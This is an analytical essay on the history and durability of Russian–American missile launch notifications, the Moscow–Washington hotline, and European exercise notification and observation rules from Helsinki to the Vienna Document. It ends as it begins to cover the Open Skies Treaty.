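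Two days later Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, including military ones, unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria within hours. Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast while pressing Israel to accept a ceasefire, which took hold that day. The hotline reduced the chance that Johnson would misunderstand Kosygin, but it did not make Kosygin's position less dangerous.

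Leaders relied on the hotline less during the October 1973 war. Leonid Brezhnev used it on 23 October to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. But the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered Brezhnev's most alarming message, a 24 October warning that the Soviet Union might act alone, by reading it to Henry Kissinger over an ordinary telephone. That night the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide. It did not use the hotline to explain the alert. Kissinger wanted Moscow to notice the alert and worry about it, so he had little reason to offer reassurance. He and Dobrynin also had a private channel by then, which they both preferred. A hotline's value therefore depends on whether leaders want to be understood and whether they have a better channel.

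The 1971 agreements also required governments to admit accidents, which they have been reluctant to do. In November 1979, a training program loaded by mistake into the American warning system showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked their radars and found nothing. After the press reported the incident, Brezhnev complained to President Carter about the danger. The United States had agreed to give notice of warning-system incidents that could create a risk of nuclear war, but it had not told Moscow about this one as it happened. The false alarm was embarrassing, and officials could argue that it had ended too quickly to count.

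Much less is known about the period since 2022. On 1 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the two militaries opened a separate telephone line between US European Command and the Russian defence ministry. American officials said in November 2022 that they had used it once, over Russian operations near important Ukrainian infrastructure. On 20 November 2024 Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin spokesman, said that a secure line between the presidents existed and could carry video, but that it was not in use. Presidents and their aides have since talked often by other means, and the generals' channel was restored in February 2026. The hotline is durable in that it remains available, but there is no public evidence that it has calmed a crisis in this war.

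### From the 1971 agreement to the 1988 agreement

The duty to announce launches also began in September 1971. The Accidents Measures Agreement required each side to report accidents and to give advance notice of any planned missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other. This left out most tests, because Soviet missiles fired from Central Asia to Kamchatka never left Soviet territory, and American missiles fired from California to the Marshall Islands left American territory but did not obviously fly towards the Soviet Union. SALT II, the arms treaty of 1979, would have extended the duty to multiple launches and to other launches that went beyond national territory, but the United States never ratified it.

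The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up new centres for exchanging notices before they widened the duty to give notice of launches. In the early 1980s Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as Secretary of the Navy, proposed crisis centres where Americans and Soviets would work together. The Reagan administration preferred a more modest arrangement, and in September 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, each with its own national staff. The centres began work in 1988. The American centre is part of the State Department, and the Russian one is part of the Ministry of Defence. Their officers exchange notices around the clock in agreed formats over a dedicated link. They do not negotiate, and the hotline is reserved for leaders.

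The two foreign ministers then signed the Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement in Moscow on 31 May 1988. It took effect at once and is short enough to summarise in full:

- It covers every launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which flies from one continent to another, and every launch of a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). Direction and distance don't matter.
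- The notice must arrive at least 24 hours ahead, through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.
- It contains the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down, with coordinates for the last of these.
- For a launch from a submarine, the sender needs to name only the sea or bay, or a quarter of an ocean.
- A notice stays valid for four days from the planned date. Within those days the sender may postpone or cancel without another message.

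The third and fourth points show how the negotiators handled secrecy. A precise launch point would reveal a submarine's position, so the agreement requires an area too large to search. The sender also does not have to describe the missile, the number of warheads or the purpose of the test. The four-day rule helps engineers, since test launches are often delayed, but it makes the notice slightly less informative.

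The centres took on more work as arms treaties multiplied. By early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited both sides' long-range nuclear weapons. Most of these notices were not about launches but about other events, such as the movement of a missile from one base to another. In 2013 the two governments also agreed to use the centres for serious cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. This is a partial precedent for the AI incident channel, because the governments used an existing line with trained staff to deal with a danger that its founders had not considered.

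### How a notice helps a warning officer

Infrared satellites can detect the heat of a large rocket's exhaust within about a minute of launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later, once it rises above their horizon. Computers then estimate where it will land. An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and a missile from a nearby submarine may take ten or fifteen minutes. Officers have to use part of that time to decide whether to alert their president.

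Early-warning crews who have received notice of a launch know roughly when and where it will occur and where the missile should land. Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military commentator, explained in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) that the crews can then track the missile with less risk of mistaking it for an attack. They can stand down if the track matches the notice, and they learn early if it doesn't, for instance because the missile is heading somewhere else.

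A simple calculation shows how much this can matter, and also where the system is fragile. Suppose an officer sees *n* harmless launches a year and expects *a* attacks a year that would begin with a single visible missile. Let *r* be the share of harmless launches for which a notice reaches the officer, and *c* the share of attacks that an enemy would disguise with a false notice. The odds that a given launch is an attack are then:

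$$\text{with a matching notice: } \frac{a\,c}{n\,r} \qquad\qquad \text{without one: } \frac{a\,(1-c)}{n\,(1-r)}$$

In an invented example, there are 20 harmless launches a year and one such attack in a thousand years. Notices of harmless launches reach the officer 99% of the time, and an enemy would send a false notice in one attack out of ten. Without notices, the odds that any given launch is an attack would be about 1 in 20,000. With notices, the odds fall to about 1 in 200,000 for a launch that matches its notice and rise to about 1 in 220 for a launch with no notice.

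With advance notice, the officer faces an unexplained launch once every five years instead of twenty times a year, but each one looks about ninety times more alarming than a launch did before. If notices reached the officer only 90% of the time, the odds that an unannounced launch was an attack would be about 1 in 2,200, because crews would be used to missing messages. So the better the system works, the more dangerous a single lost message becomes. Real officers also consider the number of missiles, their direction and the political situation, which would usually matter more than a missing notice. Still, a lost message did cause an alarm in January 1995.

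### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The four-stage rocket climbed to more than 1,400 kilometres, much higher than the research rockets Russian crews were used to seeing from there. A Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula detected it. To the crew it looked like a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea, and the discarded stages looked something like separating warheads.

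A single missile made little sense as a full attack, but Russian planners had long worried that an attack might open with one nuclear explosion at high altitude, which would blind radars and disrupt communications before the main force arrived. The warning went up the chain of command, and the system Russian leaders use to confer about a nuclear response was activated. Within several minutes, radar data showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, about 24 minutes after launch. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

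Norway's foreign ministry had written to Russia and other countries on 21 December, five weeks before the launch, giving a launch window of several weeks. The message reached Russian diplomats but not the radar crew. The 1988 agreement did not apply, since Norway was not a party and a research rocket is not an ICBM, but its procedures would have avoided the failure. Notices under the agreement go to an office inside the defence ministry that is staffed day and night, and they expire after four days. Norway's letter covered several weeks and went to a ministry that has no part in missile warning, so it was easy to overlook.

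Some writers describe the morning as the closest approach to nuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. Sceptics point out that a single rocket flying away from Russia was unlikely to lead anyone to order a launch, that there is no sign that Russian missile forces prepared to fire, and that Yeltsin, then losing support over a badly run war in Chechnya, had reason to present himself as in command. The sceptics are probably right that war was not minutes away. Even so, a scientific experiment in a calm year set off a warning that reached the top of the Russian state, and the same radar track would have been harder to dismiss during a crisis.

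### A warning centre that never opened

After 1995, sharing the warning data itself seemed a better remedy. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to this in principle in September 1998. A trial followed at the turn of the millennium, when both governments feared that computers would misread the year 2000 and produce false alarms. For several weeks, Russian officers sat beside American officers at an air force base in Colorado and watched a display of missile launches around the world.

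In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work side by side and could ask each other about unusual radar readings. A second agreement, in December, was to extend notices to shorter-range missiles, most space launches and research rockets like the Norwegian one.

The centre never opened. The two sides argued over who would pay taxes on the equipment and who would be liable if something went wrong, and then over American missile defence. Later attempts to revive it failed. The tax and liability disputes seem minor enough that a government that badly wanted the centre could have settled them. But a shared building needs a budget, a lease, legal protection for foreign staff and continued goodwill in several ministries, and a problem with any of these can delay the project. The 1988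 agreement needed only two offices that already existed. The centre was meant to catch cases that notices miss, so its failure left a gap.

Other governments have copied the cheaper part:

| Arrangement | Parties | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | United States, Soviet Union (now Russia) | Notice of launches beyond national territory towards the other side |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | United States, Soviet Union (now Russia) | At least 24 hours' notice of every ICBM and SLBM launch |
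| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | 145 states | Notice of ballistic missile and space launches; yearly declarations; not legally binding |
| Missile test agreement, 2005 | India, Pakistan | At least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests |
| Launch notification agreement, 2009 | China, Russia | Notice of ballistic missile and space launches; extended in 2020 for ten years |

The India–Pakistan pact gives longer warning because the countries are neighbours and a missile could arrive within minutes. It also keeps tests away from the border. But it leaves out cruise missiles, which fly low under power like an aircraft, so it did not apply when India accidentally fired one into Pakistan in March 2022. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody.

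The Hague Code has the most members and the weakest requirements. Member governments promise to give notice of launches, but nobody can penalise them if they do not. Russia stopped sending notices for a time from 2008, partly because the United States was not sending its own. A paper written around the code's tenth anniversary conceded that the code had fallen short of its founders' hopes, according to a summary on the site that hosts Corgeron and Marcuz (2026), *Russia Conducted New Sarmat ICBM Test*. China, which has a large and growing missile force, has never joined.

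### New START's suspension

In February 2023, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START, under which Russia and the United States had exchanged much more information than the launch notices they gave each other under the 1988 agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* lists his reasons as British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to bring about Russia's strategic defeat in Ukraine. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits on numbers and continue to give notice of launches under the 1988 agreement.

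Five weeks later that promise looked doubtful. On 29 March the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters that "there won't be notifications at all", whatever the United States did. Interfax's *All forms of New START notifications, including test launch warnings, suspended* quotes this as his answer to a question about test launches. The next day Ryabkov clarified that Russia would keep giving notice of launches voluntarily and had told Washington so in a written note, according to TASS's *Russia to continue voluntary notifications with US for missile launches*.

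This may have been a change of policy or only a careless answer. Ryabkov had also spoken of "any kind of work done under the treaty", and the 1988 agreement is a separate document. The February promise makes carelessness more likely. If so, the episode is weaker evidence of durability than it seems, because Moscow may never have come close to stopping. But as the calculation above suggests, the confusion was itself risky, because for a day American officers could not be sure what a missing notice would mean. When Isachenkov reported the correction for the Associated Press in *Russia pledges to continue missile test notices under Cold War-era deal*, it was still unclear whether the old agreement covered every test that New START had, and Ryabkov would not say.

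The first public test came within two weeks, on 11 April, when Russia fired an ICBM from the Astrakhan region to a range in Kazakhstan. Ryabkov said Russia had sent notice "as usual", according to Interfax's *Russia notifies U.S. about ICBM test launch*. The missile flew nowhere near the United States, so the 1971 rule alone would hardly have required notice.

Washington called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid and stopped sending its own twice-yearly data in March 2023, the US State Department (2025) reported to Congress. On 1 June it began to withhold other information, including telemetry (the data a missile transmits in flight) and notices of the locations of missiles and launchers, according to Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023). The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START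 Treaty* (2023) described these steps as lawful countermeasures. *New START Treaty*, by NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear risks, also lists inspections among the countermeasures.

The United States exempted launch notices from its retaliation. Two days later, TASS quoted Ryabkov as noting that the United States intended, "at least, in words", to keep following the 1988 agreement, and he said Russia would do the same. Both governments had cut off other information to punish each other but chose to keep exchanging launch notices.

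| Information | Basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM and SLBM launches, 24 hours ahead | 1988 agreement | Both sides continue |
| Twice-yearly data on nuclear forces | New START | Both sides stopped in March 2023 |
| Status and location of missiles and launchers | New START | Russia stopped after its suspension; the United States stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Telemetry from test flights | New START | Russia stopped after its suspension; the United States stopped on 1 June 2023 |
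| New Russian missiles leaving the Votkinsk factory, 48 hours ahead | New START | Russia stopped after its suspension |

The last row comes from the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, which explains that the notice helped American satellites follow new missiles. The same two governments kept one kind of notice and dropped the others, in the same months and through the same offices.

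### After the treaty expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972. Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did too, but Washington never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). President Trump said he wanted a better treaty.

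Launch notices did not depend on the treaty, and they continued after it ended. In early March the United States fired an unarmed Minuteman III from California towards Kwajalein, in the Marshall Islands. When reporters asked Ryabkov whether Moscow had received notice, he answered that the 1988 agreement "is working", according to B92's *Moscow admits* (2026). C4Defence, a Turkish defence magazine, reports more directly that he confirmed that the United States had given notice. Peskov had also confirmed notice of a Minuteman test in November 2025, before the treaty ended, according to Fakti's *US Notifies Russia Before Today's Launch of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (2025).

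A harder case followed on 12 May 2026, when Russia tested the Sarmat, a heavy ICBM that can probably carry up to ten warheads. At least three earlier tests had failed, and another failure would have been slightly easier to hide if the launch had not been announced. The Kremlin said it had notified the United States, according to AFP's *Russia tests long-range missile after US nuclear treaty expires* (2026). Corgeron and Marcuz think the launch had probably been delayed by a few weeks. Since a notice expires after four days, Russia would have had to send a new one if it had already announced the earlier date.

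The timing that month shows why governments might want such notices when relations are poor, since officers on both sides had several events to interpret in one week. Russia began a three-day nuclear exercise on 19 May, with hundreds of missile launchers and at least eight strategic missile submarines. On the second day, the United States tested another Minuteman III, The Washington Times (2026) reported. On the third, Russia's strategic forces held large-scale drills. Liang (2026) points out in *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* that these normally take place in the autumn.

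Most public confirmation of these notices comes from Russian officials, who have an interest in looking responsible, but some comes from the American side. In March 2024 a Pentagon official said that Russia had given notice of a Yars missile launch through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, according to TASS's *Russia notifies US of Yars missile launch, Pentagon official says*. So a year after the suspension, Washington had received at least one notice. Only the Kremlin has publicly said that Russia gave notice of the Sarmat test. Neither government publishes its notices, so outsiders cannot calculate how often they arrive late or contain errors.

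In August 2026 the United States and 40 other states called on every country that launches long-range missiles or space rockets to give at least 24 hours' notice. *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, published by Norway's mission in Geneva (2026), criticises recent tests in the Pacific without naming a country, and asks for the general class of missile, the launch window, the launch area and the direction. Russia's foreign ministry called the proposal unrealistic and muddled, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026), and said it did not concern Russia, which belongs to the Hague Code and has bilateral arrangements. RT reported the ministry as saying that Russia passes launch notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis. Russia was defending these notices when little other arms control remained. Earlier that month, Kommersant had described six months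 without arms control in which Washington declined to discuss keeping the old limits.

### Why launch notices survived

The main reason is probably that a notice protects its sender. If American officers mistake a Russian test for an attack, they may strike Russia, so a government that withholds notices to punish its rival also endangers itself. Data on missile locations, by contrast, mostly helps the receiver, who can check the treaty's limits and perhaps improve its targeting. Withholding that data puts pressure on the other side at less risk to the sender. The Associated Press interpreted Russia's suspension as this kind of pressure, meant to discourage Western support for Ukraine.

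It also helped that the 1988 agreement was legally separate from New START. The preamble to New START, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), refers to a new strategic relationship built on "mutual trust, openness, predictability, and cooperation". Once that relationship had gone, Russian leaders could present the treaty as out of date. The 1988 agreement depends only on a shared wish to avoid a mistake, and it has no expiry date. If the duty to announce launches had existed only in New START, it would have been covered by Putin's suspension in 2023 and lapsed in 2026. Officials might have saved it in some other form, but they would have had to negotiate that during their other disputes.

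A sceptic could answer that the notices survive because they require little of either country. Both countries already close airspace and sea areas before a test to protect pilots and sailors, and analysts used such public warnings to work out where the Sarmat had flown from. A government that publishes a danger zone gives up little more by sending a private message. In its Geneva statement, the United States used almost the same point to promote notification arrangements, saying that they do not constrain any state's military development or operational needs.

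That objection is right that the agreement requires little of either side, but it understates the benefit. A public warning to mariners may not say that the hazard is a nuclear-capable missile, and nothing guarantees that the warning reaches a radar crew. Norway's 1994 letter contained the right information but did not reach the Russian radar crew. The 1988 agreement mainly makes delivery more reliable, through a fixed format, a deadline and an office staffed around the clock. These measures could matter a great deal when a launch might otherwise be mistaken for an attack. It is unknown whether they ever have, because a prevented false alarm leaves no trace, and no public record identifies a launch that either side would have mistaken for an attack without notice.

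The agreement also covers fewer weapons in practice than it once did. It dates from 1988 and applies only to ICBMs and SLBMs. At the time, an arms treaty was eliminating both sides' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, but that treaty ended in 2019. On 21 November 2024, the day after Peskov said the presidents' line was not in use, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, and its launch looks much like that of a larger missile. Peskov said Russia had no duty to announce the launch but had sent an automatic warning through the risk reduction centre about thirty minutes beforehand. The Pentagon confirmed receiving brief notice through that channel.

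Half an hour's notice is far less than a day's, and Russia may have wanted to impress Washington as well as reassure it. But Russia still used the centre to keep American officers from misreading the launch, even though it was firing in combat at a country the United States was arming. It could as easily have chosen not to use the centre. The agreement also does not cover cruise missiles, including the nuclear-powered Burevestnik that Russia tested in October 2025.

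Closing these gaps would take new talks. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps for managing those risks.

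## Notice and observation of military exercises in Europe

Notice of a missile launch helps an officer who has minutes to decide. An invading army needs weeks to gather tanks, fuel and ammunition, which gives its neighbours more time, but a large exercise requires the same preparations. To help each other tell an exercise from an invasion, the states of Europe and North America began in 1975 to announce large exercises in advance and let foreign officers watch. They tightened the rules considerably over the next two decades. Russia learned to work around the rules, and in 2022 and 2023 it stopped complying with most of them.

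### Exercises as cover

In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies held exercises in and around Czechoslovakia, and in August they invaded it. They may have come close to doing the same in Poland, where the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging communist rule. According to a CIA report (1983), an exercise called Soyuz-80 was due to start on 9 December 1980 as cover for sending in fifteen divisions. Moscow cancelled it on 6 or 7 December. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders had decided to invade.

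Soviet officers had similar fears about NATO. In the autumn of 1983, 170 flights under radio silence brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe for exercises. The exercises ended with Able Archer, in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, describes an unprecedented Soviet military reaction and Soviet fear of a surprise attack.

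Advance notification makes it harder for a government to use an exercise as cover for an attack, though it can't prevent such an attack. If the government announces the exercise, foreign officers may come to watch. If it doesn't, a large concentration of troops is itself a warning.

### Helsinki, Stockholm and Vienna

In the negotiations for the *Helsinki Final Act*, Western governments proposed 60 days' notice of large manoeuvres and the Soviet Union proposed five, according to a 1977 intelligence paper declassified by the US Department of State (2014). The thirty-five states settled on 21 days. Both superpowers wanted the measures to be voluntary, and NATO did not want limits on its own exercises. The Soviet Union had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers, which excluded most of its territory.

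| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Exercises to announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | At least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Foreign observers | Voluntary | Required from 17,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections on demand | None | Up to three a year in each country | Up to three a year, plus visits to check data on forces |
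| Very large exercises | No limit | Over 40,000 only if in the yearly calendar; over 75,000 only if announced more than a year ahead | One over 40,000 in three years |

Inspection was the largest change at Stockholm. Under the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), a government that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection. The host had to answer within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. They then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. The host could keep them out of sensitive sites, but it couldn't refuse the inspection by disputing the reasons for it. It could refuse if it had already received three inspections that year, or one from the same country. The rules also covered all of Europe, including the Soviet Union as far as the Urals.

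The first Vienna Document (1990) added a yearly exchange of data on forces and a procedure for asking about unusual military activity, with a reply due within 48 hours. The 1992 version lowered the thresholds to roughly their present level because armies were shrinking. Like the earlier rules, the Vienna Documents are political commitments, not treaties, so a state that breaks them faces no legal penalty.

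### What the two alliances announced

By February 1979 NATO members had announced thirteen manoeuvres above the Helsinki threshold and invited observers to nine, according to NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979). The Warsaw Pact had announced nine and invited observers to five. NATO members had also announced fifteen smaller exercises, though the rules only encouraged them to do so. Hungary had announced two smaller exercises, one a day ahead and the other on the day it began.

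Observers at Warsaw Pact exercises often had only a few hours, poor briefings and a staged demonstration to watch. The Pact's members also declined every invitation to NATO exercises until the second half of 1977, when the Soviet Union accepted one. This assessment is NATO's own, so it may overstate the contrast between the two alliances. But NATO also recorded that both had announced every manoeuvre above the threshold, although it had no incentive to credit the Pact with doing so.

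Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, gives totals for 1975 to 1986 in an article for the OSCE, the organisation that the Helsinki conference became. States announced 72 large manoeuvres, and observers attended 47 of them (65%). States also announced 53 smaller ones, and observers attended 19. These figures can't show how many exercises went unannounced, and an observer who saw a staged assault counts the same as one who spent a week with the troops.

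Notice of exercises continued even when relations were at their worst. The Soviet side gave the full 21 days' notice for the Warsaw Pact exercise Shield 82 (NATO, 1982) and for two Soviet exercises that the British government described to Parliament in January 1984. It invited observers to the smaller of those two, with 23,000 troops, but apparently not to the one with 26,000 (Hansard, 1984). That summer Moscow announced an exercise of 60,000 troops in East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and the southern Baltic, but invited no observers (Hansard, 1984). The Soviet military met the Helsinki requirements but did little that Helsinki only encouraged, such as inviting observers.

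### Zapad-81

In one important case, the Soviet Union gave less information than the rules required. On 14 August 1981 Moscow announced manoeuvres called Zapad-81 ("West-81") in the Baltic Sea and in two military districts near Poland. They began on 4 September, exactly 21 days later. Under the *Final Act*, a notice is to give the type and number of forces taking part. This one gave neither, according to NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981), and Western diplomats who asked at two Moscow ministries were not told. About 100,000 troops took part, four times the threshold for notification.

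Solidarity was holding its first national congress in Gdańsk that week. On 8 September, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *War games*, Soviet television announced that Wojciech Jaruzelski, Poland's prime minister and defence minister, was at the exercise's command centre with other Eastern defence ministers. TASS accused the congress of trying to seize power. Earlier that year, NATO (1981) had described manoeuvres in and around Poland as an implicit breach of the promise not to threaten force.

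The missing numbers left other governments unsure how large the exercise would be, which probably suited Moscow. But a complete notice might have frightened Poles just as much, because the exercise was meant to be seen. The Soviet leadership wanted the other side to worry, as Kissinger did when he left the 1973 alert unexplained.

The *Final Act* gave other states no way to check or to compel an answer. The main consequence came more than two years after Zapad-81, when the Reagan administration found in a report to Congress that "inadequate notification" of the exercise had violated a political commitment (Reagan Library, 1984).

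### Did the Stockholm rules cause the thaw?

Negotiators in Stockholm made little progress on better rules in 1984 and 1985 but reached agreement in September 1986. Relations improved quickly afterward, though the timing alone doesn't show that the agreement was the cause.

There is some evidence for this. The Soviet Union had resisted inspection on its own soil for decades, but in Stockholm it accepted inspections that it could not refuse. A Western government that doubted Gorbachev's intentions could now send officers to look. *Accord at Stockholm*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls the accord the first arms control agreement since SALT II, signed in 1979. Most of the larger steps came later. The Warsaw Pact announced a defensive doctrine in May 1987, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, with much more intrusive inspections, followed in December. According to Richter,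 the first mutual observations, in 1987, confirmed that states were complying, and contact between officers helped to build trust.

The evidence that the thaw came first is stronger. The states and their mandate had stayed the same throughout, and the main change was in Moscow, where Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Richter describes Gorbachev's reforms as an unexpected boost to the talks, and concludes that states could strengthen the early measures once they had a general understanding about détente. By the last days the two sides were mostly bargaining over numbers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, NATO accepted higher thresholds than it wanted, Moscow lowered its own figure slightly, and NATO's military advisers thought the difference hardly mattered.

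The periods before and after Stockholm are also evidence against the idea that the rules caused better relations. States followed the Helsinki rules fairly well from 1975, yet relations collapsed within five years. Those rules were weak, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But the Vienna rules were stronger than Stockholm's, and they did not prevent the decline after 2014 either. Political change in Moscow probably made the Stockholm agreement possible, and the inspections then helped convince other governments that the change was real.

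### Staying under the threshold

A rule that applies only to exercises above a certain size gives governments a reason to stay just below it, or to appear to. Soon after Helsinki, American officials considered a similar way to avoid giving notice. States had promised to announce manoeuvres, but could decide for themselves whether to announce troop movements. Declassified cables described by Unredacted show that the officials thought they could call Reforger, the yearly exercise that brought troops across the Atlantic, a "movement" and so not have to announce it.

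Unredacted offers only a conjecture that Washington gave no notice of the 1983 exercises, and NATO's count up to 1979 suggests that its members did announce their large manoeuvres. But Able Archer was mainly a headquarters exercise, which involves few troops in the field, so a rule based on troop numbers would probably have missed the most alarming part of that autumn, however the exercise was labelled.

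Splitting an exercise is a better way to avoid these requirements than renaming it. Under the Stockholm and Vienna rules, troops count together only if they take part in the same activity under a single operational command. A government that exercised 60,000 troops under one command would have to invite observers from every other participating state and would use up its allowance of one exercise above 40,000 in three years. If it split them into five exercises of 12,000, each with its own commander, it would have to give five notices but invite no observers. Seven exercises of about 8,600 would require no notices or observers.

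Western governments accused Russia of something like this over Zapad-2017, an exercise Russia and Belarus held from 14 to 20 September 2017. The two governments said about 12,700 troops would take part, which was above the threshold for notice but 300 below the threshold for observers. Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, expected more than 100,000. Afterwards Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary-general, said the exercise had involved far more troops and a larger area than announced. Belarus voluntarily invited some foreign officers, and Russia offered visits, but NATO complained that short guided visits were no substitute for the briefings and access that the Vienna Document guarantees.

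The two sides were partly counting different things. Russian forces held other drills at the same time, from the Arctic to the Baltic, which Moscow treated as separate exercises and NATO saw as parts of one large rehearsal for war. The Vienna thresholds count land forces in a single exercise, while some Western totals included sailors, aircrews and other personnel. The Russian figure may therefore have been defensible under the rules as written, even if it badly understated the scale of the activity. Inspectors could not easily have settled the matter, because they can count tanks in one area for 48 hours but can't see who is giving orders to whom.

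Some of the alarm before Zapad 2017 was exaggerated. Litzenberger (2017), in *Beyond Zapad 2017*, acknowledged that Russia did not use the exercise as a pretext for an attack or leave troops behind in Belarus, but was more worried by a long pattern of Russian exercises arranged to avoid commitments on notice and observation. Hughes (2021), in *Undermining a measure of confidence*, found the same concern throughout NATO's responses to Soviet and Russian exercises from 1980 to 2017. Apparent breaches of the rules alarmed the alliance more consistently than the size of the forces did. Hughes compares the rules to a tripwire, because breaking them suggests hostile intent. The rules can therefore be useful even when a government evades them, but they can also cause a dispute over paperwork to be mistaken for preparation for war.

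The other loophole is the snap inspection, which tests whether troops are ready by giving them no warning. Both the Stockholm and Vienna rules let a government wait until such a test starts to announce it, and exclude observers unless it lasts more than 72 hours. Richter reads the Stockholm limits on very large exercises as ruling out snap exercises of that size, but Russia has not followed that reading. On 26 February 2014 President Putin ordered a snap inspection of about 150,000 troops while Russian soldiers were seizing Crimea. In the spring of 2021 Russia held another near Ukraine and elsewhere, officially with more than 300,000 troops, without warning or foreign observers. The Jamestown Foundation doubts that the official figures for troops and equipment are consistent with each other.

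### What Russia stopped doing

Verification visits were already rarer by then. Under an extra agreement with Russia, Finnish officers had visited a Russian base every year from 2016 to 2019, but the pandemic prevented visits in 2020 and 2021. In early January 2022, Russia suspended visits under the Vienna Document as well, citing the pandemic, while its army was gathering around Ukraine.

NATO estimated that about 30,000 Russian troops were in Belarus in February 2022 for an exercise that Moscow said would stay within the Vienna Document's thresholds. Ukraine used the document's procedure to ask Russia to explain its deployments, and Russia did not attend the meeting that followed. The exercise was due to end on 20 February. On 24 February, Russian forces invaded Ukraine, some of them from Belarus.

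The rules had addressed this danger since 1975, and they did not prevent it. Russia's refusal to explain itself did give some warning, but by then American intelligence was giving much more specific warnings from sources that did not depend on Russian consent.

On 6 March 2023 Russia confirmed that it had stopped supplying the yearly data on its forces, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, although it did not renounce the Vienna Document. A Russian diplomat gave TASS three reasons: the Czech Republic had suspended its obligations towards Russia in July 2022, Ukraine had announced in November that it would withhold its own data, and Ukraine's army might use Russian data. The last reason is hard to dismiss, because the exchange lists where units are based and what weapons they have, and Ukraine, one of the recipients, was at war with Russia.

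States still invite observers to some exercises. American officers watched part of Zapad-2025 in Belarus in September 2025. Poland was holding its own exercise at the same time, with more than 30,000 troops, and Belarusian officials called that exercise a source of concern, according to the European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the western front*.

By December 2026 Russia had still not withdrawn from the Vienna Document, but it showed no sign of having resumed the data exchange or the visits. Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026) reported that Yulia Zhdanova, head of Russia's delegation to the Vienna arms control talks, considered talks with the West on conventional arms unfeasible until the root causes of the security crisis were addressed. A day later, Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control*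 (2026) reported her doubts that the OSCE should have any part in a future arms control system. Russia still uses its OSCE seat to complain about other countries' exercises. In October its envoy called a NATO air exercise near Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, an undisguised threat of force.

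## Observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty

An aircraft with a camera can photograph much of what a host doesn't show to foreign officers visiting its military exercises. President Eisenhower offered the Soviet Union an exchange of such flights in 1955, but Moscow refused, and the idea was never put into practice during the Cold War. The Open Skies Treaty was signed in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and took effect in 2002. Its members flew over one another about 1,500 times before the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. The treaty therefore began when relations were good and broke down as they worsened.

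### Why Moscow refused

Eisenhower made his offer at a conference in Geneva in July 1955. He would let unarmed Soviet aircraft make unlimited flights over the United States if American aircraft could do the same over the Soviet Union (Bell and Wier, 2019, *Open Skies Treaty*). In a speech quoted in the OSCE's *20 years of Open Skies*, he described the offer as protection against "the possibility of a great surprise attack". Each government could look for signs of an attack and relax a little if it found none.

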